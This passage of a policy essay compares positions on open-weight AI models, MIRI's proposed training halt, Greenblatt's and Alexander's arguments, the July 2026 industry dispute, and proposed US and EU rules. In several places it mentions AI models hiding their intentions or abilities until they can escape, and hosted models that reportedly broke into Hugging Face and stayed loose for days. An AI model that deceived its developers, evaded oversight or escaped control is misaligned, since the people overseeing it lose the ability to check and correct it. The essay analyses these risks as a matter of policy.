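The summary doesn't mention open weights, but these limits would keep most new models from being released openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full draft, estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models. Nobody could legally train another model on that scale, whether they planned to publish the weights or only host the model. People could presumably keep using older weights, since the draft aims to preserve access to current, safe applications. But the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would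 almost certainly count as a large cluster, so even a downloaded copy of that model would have to run under supervision.

If takeover by an AI system is the main danger, MIRI has good reason to concentrate on training, because a system could escape from its developer's servers without anyone publishing it. The draft adds that a halt would also help against misuse and mass unemployment. This resembles the coverage claim, which is more plausible for a halt than for controls on spread because a halt would also stop hosted models from improving. But a halt would require much greater sacrifices than controls on spread. The draft concedes that the world would forgo beneficial abilities and that the United States would give up its lead.

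The plan needs both the United States and China. By the draft's estimate, an American pause alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures showing interest in an international agreement.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, shares MIRI's fear of AI takeover but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about open weights. Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* appeared in 2025, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt suspected that other companies' models were close to the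 same point, and put the chance at perhaps 35% for OpenAI's o3.

He estimates that publishing the weights of models with this ability would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published them and companies put strong safeguards on hosted models. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic.

Greenblatt says Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, and that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his figure of 100,000. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people.

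Greenblatt probably has larger pandemics in mind, since he describes the possible harm as heavy-tailed, meaning that rare and extreme events make up much of the average. For example, if open models added a 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, that would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. A further 0.007% chance, about 1 in 14,000, of a pandemic that kills a billion people would add 70,000, bringing the total to 100,000. The estimate is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on events for which there is no record. Greenblatt calls it quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

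The figure also doesn't apply to each new release. Once one model with this ability is public, the next adds far fewer deaths, because attackers can already use the first.

### Why he still wouldn't campaign against open weights

If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. Greenblatt doubts that publishing a model instead of hosting it has ordinary benefits that large. If these were the only considerations, he would think publishing did more harm than good.

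But he also believes there is roughly a 30% chance of AI takeover, and expects that takeover and other dangers from AI will kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce that risk by letting outside researchers do safety work that is impossible without the weights. The public and politicians may also take the dangers more seriously when anyone can try a powerful model.

Greenblatt doesn't calculate how large these benefits must be, but his figures are enough for a rough estimate. With 8 billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release reduced this total by 1 part in 16,000, it would prevent 100,000 deaths, as many as he expects it to cause. On these numbers, even a tiny contribution to safety research would justify the release.

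By the same arithmetic, the expected deaths would double if open weights increased the danger of takeover by 1 part in 16,000, for example by helping more people to build stronger AI. Greenblatt accepts that open weights also have this effect, but thinks the benefits to safety are probably larger. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about which is bigger. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely would need a much larger proportional reduction in the danger to justify release, and should probably oppose it if they accept Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths.

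He doesn't campaign for open weights either, and describes release as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He advises people worried about takeover to avoid a damaging fight with supporters of open models, and instead to press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and be honest about the dangers. He would also press companies to filter virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by a half or two thirds, and to support better screening of DNA orders, which could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. If filtering halved the risk and screening removed 60% of the rest, expected deaths would fall from 100,000 to 20,000, which would save more lives than many campaigns against a particular release could.

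### What would change his mind

Greenblatt thinks releasing model weights will probably become harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that speed up research into new bioweapons, but expects releasing their weights to be bad too. He also opposes releases that would reveal important new training methods to competitors.

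Other changes would weaken his case for tolerating open weights. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models, publishing the weights would add less to safety research. If he trusted governments and companies to handle later dangers well, he would see little reason to accept the deaths. Solving the problem of controlling AI might instead make him favour open release of very capable models, if the danger from bioweapons was manageable.

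His first two conditions look much closer than they did in 2025. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said leading companies might soon automate AI research. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. Breaking into other companies' computers doesn't show that a model could survive there unaided, and these models were hosted, not open-weight. But open-weight models have recently trailed hosted ones by only a few months, so an open model may meet Greenblatt's conditions soon after a hosted one does.

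Even then, he isn't sure campaigning would be worthwhile, because he expects companies and governments to lose interest in publishing such models. He also rejects the idea of opposing today's releases to set a precedent for later ones, because that would take a large fight for a doubtful gain.

Commenters on the essay challenged both sides of the calculation. One said that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a developer could publish only its small models and keep most of the benefit to research. Another replied that people did use Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama and would increasingly use bigger models. The objection about model size is probably the most useful, because anyone could test it by counting which models safety papers use.

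Another commenter doubted the danger, since terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill many people and have rarely used them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk considerably, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. Someone else thought 0.1% was too low. Commenters also worried about effects the estimate leaves out. A wave of bioterrorism might damage a society's judgement just when it had to make decisions about AI. A country such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model, could retrain a published one. A dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing and then escape permanently when its developer published it.

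### Waiting for a small disaster

Greenblatt tolerates open weights partly because they may help with safety. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supports a similar policy for more political reasons. He thinks open weights probably can't last, but he would stay neutral until a first, small disaster persuades everyone else.

Alexander argues that governments hate preparing for a threat but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has done some damage. He thinks campaigners should therefore use their limited influence on dangers whose first visible sign would come too late. One such danger is takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He sees hacking differently, because he expects that if criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban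 the models long before the internet collapsed.

He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, though less confidently. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might therefore kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and he thinks even that would bring a ban.

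He names the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt a small attack before a large one becomes possible. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, and T is the number of years between those two points, then:

chance of at least one warning = 1 − e^(−rT)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap lasts one year and attacks happen once every two years on average. The chance of a warning is then 39%. If AI made attacks four times as frequent, the chance would rise to 86%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent, and he thinks hacking would alarm governments anyway.

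A harder problem for him is that a ban would not recall the models already in circulation when the warning came. This might not matter much if those models could only double an attacker's effectiveness, but people keep finding ways to get more out of old models, and developers may have published a better one while the attackers were preparing. The warning could also go unrecognised, since investigators may never learn that an attacker used AI if the model ran on a private computer. And anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, whereas the first successful attack with a contagious virus could already be the catastrophe. Alexander's rule works well for hacking, but by his own test, waiting may be too risky for engineered pandemics, as it is for takeover.

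He wants to give open models a chance, because they let people own an AI system instead of using one on a company's terms. He would still support an otherwise good policy that happens to hurt open models, such as MIRI's draft agreement, if its advocates admit the damage. He knows of no AI safety organisation that campaigns mainly against open weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 forced many companies to take a public position on open-weight models. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expected its release to bring both a boom in new businesses and dangers nobody could yet name. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as both wary. Critics, including David Sacks, warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. US officials were also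 reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposes "premature restrictions". The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct" risks, since modified versions are hard to trace and nobody can reverse their spread. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. They add that if everyone relied on a few closed models, the failure of one could harm everyone. They ask the government to deal with unlawful distillation through narrower laws.

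By 27 July the letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Google and OpenAI had joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American AI developer to decline, Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that day in a company statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military domination or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its models' weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious faults. He thinks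 open-weight models may be worse than hosted ones on these risks. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses.

He asks for three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
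- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The first two measures would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so opposing a ban doesn't by itself rule out that the company is acting from self-interest. Amodei says protection from competition has never been his goal. But the measures fit the danger he puts first, and he had argued for them for some time.

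He agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems, but not about defence. Attackers might use a model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly with common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Center for AI Safety makes the same objection. The letter's examples mostly concern software, where Hugging Face's investigators benefited from an open model. Each side could therefore be right about the field it has in mind, which suggests different rules for models with dangerous knowledge of biology and models that are only good at hacking.

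### Is mandatory testing a ban in effect?

Alexander noticed that Anthropic's support was limited to open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so he seems to imply that a test applied equally to open and closed models would soon stop developers from publishing their best ones.

Whether the rule restricts open-weight models depends largely on what a model must do to pass. Suppose two identical models can help with a serious cyberattack once their safeguards are removed. The company that hosts one can satisfy examiners with monitoring, identity checks and a promise to close abusers' accounts. The company that wants to publish the other's weights can offer none of this, so its model fails. If examiners judged only raw ability, both models would fail, and nobody could sell even the hosted one. Governments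 are unlikely to choose that rule because they want companies to have the best tools.

Mandatory testing would therefore very likely act as a ban on the most capable open models, much like the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, while leaving less capable ones unrestricted. Amodei responds that tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous, and that researchers may find ways to make them safer. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on one such approach, a modular training method. A capable open model could pass the tests if such methods succeed, but if they fail, the effect on a developer like Moonshot would be the same as a ban.

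The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. In *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), a spokesman for start-ups says an outright ban would threaten the survival of hundreds of companies.

A requirement can also rule out open release without mentioning it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in the summer of 2026, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the systems it covers. Developers can't do that to copies on other people's computers, so if the bill covered a leading open-weight model, the developer could not comply after publishing the weights.

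Enforcement is the weakest part of all these proposals. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring models to pass tests for hacking, bioweapons and loss of control before they can enter the American market. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could ignore the results. A second Just Security article, from August, argues that a rushed ban would fail for that reason. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restrictions without other safeguards push people towards compressed copies and foreign services that are harder for regulators to see, and leave poorer countries more dependent on a few providers.

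Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and hopes China will cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. The evidence that it will is mixed. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, but argues that China, like the United States, cares more about who has the models than about what they do. It advises Britain not to copy any American ban.

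In the following months the US government adopted neither a ban nor mandatory tests, only the voluntary review that exempts American open-weight models. The September accusations of distillation against six Chinese companies were closer to what Amodei had asked for. The Frontier Act, whose original version would have let the government suspend models posing an "imminent catastrophic risk", had not become law by early December.

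### Which threat favours which policy

Fear of authoritarian power can support either open weights or restrictions, depending on whose power people fear. Fear of the Chinese state is a reason to limit its access to chips. One speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations wanted to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power entirely, because they still rely on it to train models and serve users. But people who fear their own government, or a handful of companies, have reason to want capable models that nobody can switch off. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks wider awareness of AI's abilities would make it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup.

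Someone who worries about several of these dangers can't address them all with one rule. Restricting open models that have expert knowledge of viruses probably conflicts least with the other aims, since safety researchers and private users seldom need that knowledge. A general ban on open models would do more against some attackers, but it would take away the independent research that Greenblatt values and the independence that Alexander values.

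| Threat | Policy on open weights it favours | Other measures it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | Withhold models above a set biological ability; allow weaker or well-filtered ones | DNA-synthesis screening, testing before release |
| AI takeover, while models add little to AI research | Tolerate release, if Greenblatt is right about the benefits to safety research | Better access for outside researchers, honest testing |
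| AI takeover, once models can speed up AI research or survive unaided | Withhold the weights | For MIRI, a halt to training such models at all, open or hosted |
| Authoritarian power abroad | No general restriction, since a state can train and use models in secret | Chip controls, action against distillation |
| Concentrated power at home | Allow release | Competition, limits on officials' control over access |

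## Do the two framings support the same policies?

People who put catastrophe first disagree among themselves about open weights, so they are unlikely to agree about everything with people whose main concern is discrimination, fraud or job loss. That disagreement is compatible with a reasonable form of the convergence claim, which is that many policies serve both groups and that each group should back them for its own reasons. This could be true of audits but not of a pause, so each policy needs to be examined separately.

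### The case for convergence

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page note from 2023, gives three examples. The centre works mainly on catastrophic risk, but it took the examples from other people's proposals for dealing with present harms. Two come from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The institute wanted developers of general-purpose models to stay legally responsible for harm, instead of using a disclaimer to pass responsibility to smaller businesses that build on the models. It also wanted regulation to cover the whole development process, including the choice of training data. The third example, from the EU's draft AI Act, is human oversight, meaning that a person can override a system's decision.

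The centre gives each measure two purposes. Liability would help victims of a biased system get compensation, and it would make carelessness expensive for a company building a far more dangerous system. Rules on training data could remove a source of bias and protect copyright holders. They might also stop a model from learning a goal its developer never intended, and the centre adds that checking the data would slow research into more capable AI. A novelist who wants payment for the use of her books may not care about slowing research, but she and the centre can still support the same rule.

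*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argues more broadly that both kinds of harm require rules at every main stage: design, training, deployment and any later retraining. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same tests can reveal toxic language, how easily users can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. They also suggest that laws against present harms might discourage open-source development, which they consider hard to regulate. If so, rules against everyday harm would reduce spread, which is the reverse of the coverage claim.

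The argument works best when one general-purpose model causes both kinds of harm. Red teaming a chatbot would not have uncovered the fault in the American hospital software, which came from predicting costs instead of illness. Tokson and colleagues accept that many specific uses of AI need their own rules too.

The most practical list comes from Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They looked for policies that could satisfy each group on its own terms, and chose these:

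- more AI expertise in government
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate
- disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management
- clear liability

To create demand for audits, Arnold and Toner suggest that the US government buy some kinds of AI only if an outside auditor has certified them. They also want a public body to supervise the auditors, as one already supervises the firms that audit public companies. None of their six policies restricts the spread of AI capabilities. Someone persuaded by them has good reason to join a coalition for audits, but no new reason to limit open weights.

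A coalition has since formed around part of this agenda. Twenty organisations wrote to the US Senate on 16 September 2026 to ask for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which both worry about extinction, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which mostly work on consumer and child protection. The head of MIRI signed as an individual.

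The letter shows that consumer groups will support an agenda aimed at preventing catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that groups focused on catastrophe will support an agenda aimed at other harms. All three demands concern advanced AI, and the main reason given is "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The letter mentions safety rules for children's use of chatbots as something else Congress should consider, but it does not mention discrimination or job loss. None of the 20 organisations is mainly a civil-rights group or a trade union.

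### Where the interests diverge

The two groups disagree most clearly about limits on who may build or hold AI. Someone who fears a lone terrorist would see a licence that keeps the most capable models with a few approved companies as useful, while someone who fears those companies' power over workers and customers would see it as making the problem worse.

A large enough threat can also seem to justify curbs on civil liberties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring everyone's use of AI would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, that would save 34,000 lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million a life. The monitoring would be worthwhile unless Americans valued their lost privacy at more than $1,000 each. If it cut the chance by 0.1 points, that threshold would rise to $10,000.

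A civil-liberties campaigner could object that the loss of privacy is certain while the 0.01 points is a guess, and that freedom from surveillance is a right, which a government may not take away just because a calculation favours doing so. Serious proposals are much narrower than this example. MIRI's draft agreement would monitor large clusters of chips, not private conversations. But the objection would be stronger if, as Toner expects, dangerous abilities became achievable on a gaming computer.

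Rules written for the largest models also miss small biased systems. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, set out in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The training of a simple model takes very roughly:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of examples × passes through the data

Fitting a hospital score with 200 weights to 50,000 patients' records in 100 passes would take about 6 billion operations. The threshold is more than ten million billion times higher.

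Lowering the threshold would not be enough to include such systems, because the bill also covers only certain kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model helped with a weapon, committed something like a serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. Even if 40,000 Dutch families had each lost €25,000 in the childcare-benefits scandal, a total of €1 billion, the harm would not have counted, because the losses came from thousands of separate decisions and involved no weapon, crime by a machine or escape from control.

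A narrow law is reasonable if other laws cover the remaining harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) openly takes this approach, focusing on frontier models rather than every question that generative AI raises. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, on subjects ranging from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI. People worried about present harms therefore have a strong interest in whether a federal law on catastrophe leaves those state laws in force.

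### Ten policies compared

The table compares ten policies that come up often in these debates. Its last column relies partly on judgement, because few organisations have taken a position on all ten.

| Policy | Harms it reaches | How it works | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Both kinds, if victims can trace the cause | Companies pay for the damage they do | Neither side in principle, though they may differ over who should pay |
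| Audits | Both kinds, depending on what auditors test | Outsiders examine a system and its developer | Neither side, but both distrust audits that companies control |
| Incident reporting | Both kinds, after a failure or near miss | Companies tell a regulator what went wrong | Neither side, though they may differ over what to report |
| Bias testing | Discrimination | Testers compare results between groups | Neither side, but it does little about catastrophe |
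| Human oversight | Wrong decisions about people; AI agents that exceed their instructions | A person can check, override or stop the system | Neither side, though a rushed reviewer may catch little |
| Security for weights | Theft, and misuse of stolen models | Developers guard against intruders and disloyal staff | Hardly anyone, unless the cost falls on small developers |
| Compute thresholds | Harms from the largest models | Rules apply above a set amount of training | Harm-focused advocates, if no other law covers small systems |
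| Release licences | Misuse of new models, including open ones | Officials approve a model before release | People on either side who fear concentrated power; some who fear takeover think release is too late a stage |
| Chip controls | Military use and catastrophic misuse abroad | Governments limit who may buy or rent chips | People who think they entrench rich countries or a few companies |
| A pause | Takeover, misuse of later models, some job loss | Developers stop training more capable models | Both sides are divided; biased systems already in use would continue |

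Supporters of the two framings agree most on measures that hold companies accountable for what they do, and least on measures that decide who may have AI at all. Securing model weights is an exception, because it limits spread and hardly anyone opposes it, but a job applicant gains almost nothing from it. A group can accept a policy without benefiting from it, but a coalition built on such policies may not last if one group keeps waiting for policies that help it.

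### Agreement on a name

Even where both groups support a policy, they may need different versions of it. With liability, for example, a company's incentive to prevent a harm depends on what it can expect to pay:

expected payment = chance of harm × chance that victims win × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring tool is certain to cost rejected applicants $100 million in lost pay, but they have only a 5% chance of finding out and winning in court. The vendor's expected payment is $5 million, a twentieth of the harm. Now suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the damage would be $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Even if the victims' families were sure to win, the developer could lose only what it owned, so its expected payment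 is $1 billion.

Liability is too weak in both cases, for opposite reasons. The job applicants need a right to know whether software scored them and how it treated people like them. To guard against the pandemic, a government could require developers to carry insurance, or fine them for carelessness before anyone is hurt. One law could include both remedies, but a campaign for "liability" might win only one.

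Audits for bias and for catastrophic risk also require different methods. An auditor can test a hiring tool for bias with ordinary statistics and the employer's records. If the tool passes 10% of men and 6% of women, a ratio of 0.6, the auditor then looks for the reason. To test whether a model could help a terrorist, an auditor may have to retrain it to remove its refusals and bring in biologists to judge the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal blueprint from OpenAI, warns that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. A general requirement for audits might therefore produce useful checks for discrimination sooner than for catastrophe, if auditors could get the data. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert reportedly did not have applicants' ages.

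The July FRONTIER Act lists four triggers for incident reports: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that three of the four require no harm, and that companies would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Reporting near misses is useful against catastrophe, but it would not detect discrimination, because each rejection looks ordinary by itself.

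Human oversight also covers two different jobs. A benefits official needs to know why the software flagged a claimant. An official with 40 files a day has about 12 minutes for each, which may be enough with that explanation, but the Dutch officials did not get one. An engineer supervising an AI agent needs a reliable way to stop it, because it can act faster than a person can check. The agent that broke into Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and checking each for ten seconds would take about 47 hours.

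### The EU AI Act and Anthropic's two frameworks

The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, addresses the two kinds of harm with separate sets of duties. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, however small the model is. Another set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

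The Act is better evidence that the two groups can support the same law than that they want the same policies, because each got something it wanted, but mostly from different articles. Their concerns do overlap in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes large-scale effects on fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have to consider whether its model spreads discrimination through the many products built on it.

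Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) also separates the problems into two frameworks. The advanced AI framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. It would require developers to publish test results, use independent evaluators and protect their model weights, and would let the government block dangerous releases. The economic framework is meant to prepare workers and share the financial benefits of AI. Discrimination is not among the four risks in the first framework or the stated aims of the second, though Anthropic wants states to stay free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

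The first framework applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. By the estimates in MIRI's draft agreement, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b each took about half that much computation or less to train. Both would fall outside the framework, although a scammer could use either. The limit is defensible if the concern is the next generation of models, but it leaves out much of the everyday misuse that should fall if the coverage claim is right.

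A shared framing does not guarantee a shared policy either, since people who all cared about catastrophe disagreed sharply about a bill proposed by Anthropic. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably likely to make blocking a dangerous model harder than it already was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

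### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main American proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
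| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable and allows limits on the pace of development |

The MONITOR Act would most directly address irreversible release, because an official would have to approve a model before its weights became public. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model even before the developer's own staff used it, which is more useful against an AI system that might escape. An emergency order under any of the bills would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

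As written, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards serving both groups. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says it would require incident reports and safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Hashim and colleagues add that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court might have trouble applying the liability rule to a biased hiring tool. The tool is meant to reject applicants, so an applicant would have to persuade the court that rejecting too many people of one race or age was an unintended action, and that the developer was responsible rather than the employer.

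The same bill would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to prohibit fully automated AI research. Slower progress would give safety researchers more time, and might give workers and employers more time to adjust. But most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues describe no test for discrimination in any of the three bills.

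People worried about present harms had the most at stake in the fight over state law. A June draft from the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the narrower July version barred states only from adding rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It preserved general laws, laws protecting children and rules for businesses that use AI. It was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So in July, groups worried about catastrophe stood to lose more state law than campaigners against discrimination did.

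*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a legal duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Such an offer could split the two groups. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might give up state laws on biased decisions in return for a power to stop a dangerous model, while someone fighting biased decisions would get very little for giving up those laws. Two days later, the 20 organisations asked the Senate to preserve the states' powers. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. The two groups had stayed united under some pressure, though the state frontier laws gave both a reason to do so.

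### What 24 experts thought would work

A RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), is less encouraging about the coalition's demands. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. Twenty-four US-based experts in AI technology and policy completed three rounds in January and February 2025, assessing whether 11 categories of legal and policy measures were desirable and feasible as ways to make a catastrophe less likely.

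The experts were not very optimistic about any category, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most were feasible. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

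The September letter therefore demanded two of the measures that these experts considered least promising. Their view doesn't show that mandatory audits would fail if Congress required them, because an expert might rate a good measure poorly if Congress seems unlikely to pass it. Such a judgement can quickly become outdated. In early 2025, no AI agent had yet broken into Hugging Face, and the three bills of late 2026 did not exist. But none of the bills has become law, so a forecast that Congress won't act could still prove right. Twenty-four experts are also too few to represent the field.

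The experts considered only catastrophic harm, so their low opinion of mandatory audits need not apply to bias audits, for which better methods exist. The measure they preferred could easily serve both groups. Romanosky and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from being sued for looking for risks. It could protect someone who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards on virology, or someone who sends a hiring service invented applications to test whether it treats applicants differently by name. The study also gives both groups a reason to oppose a federal override, because it predicts that progress will come partly from the states.

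### What the two research fields study

If the two groups' problems overlap, their research should too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, all collected by July 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two largest conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection of 383, plus others from 35 organisations and various researchers.

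They first used software to compare the words in the titles and abstracts. Then one of them read every title and abstract in random order and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks and remedies it discussed. In one pass, ethics papers could receive labels only from an ethics list, and safety papers only from a safety list. In the other, any paper could receive labels from either list, so a safety label on an ethics paper was a sign of overlap.

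Seven kinds of risk appeared in both AI ethics and AI safety papers: AI that people cannot interpret, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about data, changes in data after training, and malicious use. Both fields also worked on learning human values and resisting attacks. But ethics papers focused on discrimination and often involved the people affected, which safety papers almost never did. Most safety papers were about technical failures and robustness, with little work on reducing bias.

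The two fields sometimes study the same subject for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of AI systems so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help prevent the failure. Ethics papers treat open-weight models as a question of accountability and governance, and safety papers treat them as a source of misuse. Two researchers who study open weights can therefore recommend opposite policies.

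The language of the two fields has become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of this by making all scientific prose sound similar. The study has other weaknesses, which they largely acknowledge. Its ethics papers come from two conferences, so it misses ethics research published in law or philosophy. Its selection of safety organisations may be biased, and abstracts seldom state which laws their authors would support. The study is good evidence that the fields work on shared problems, but it measured topics, not agreement on policy.

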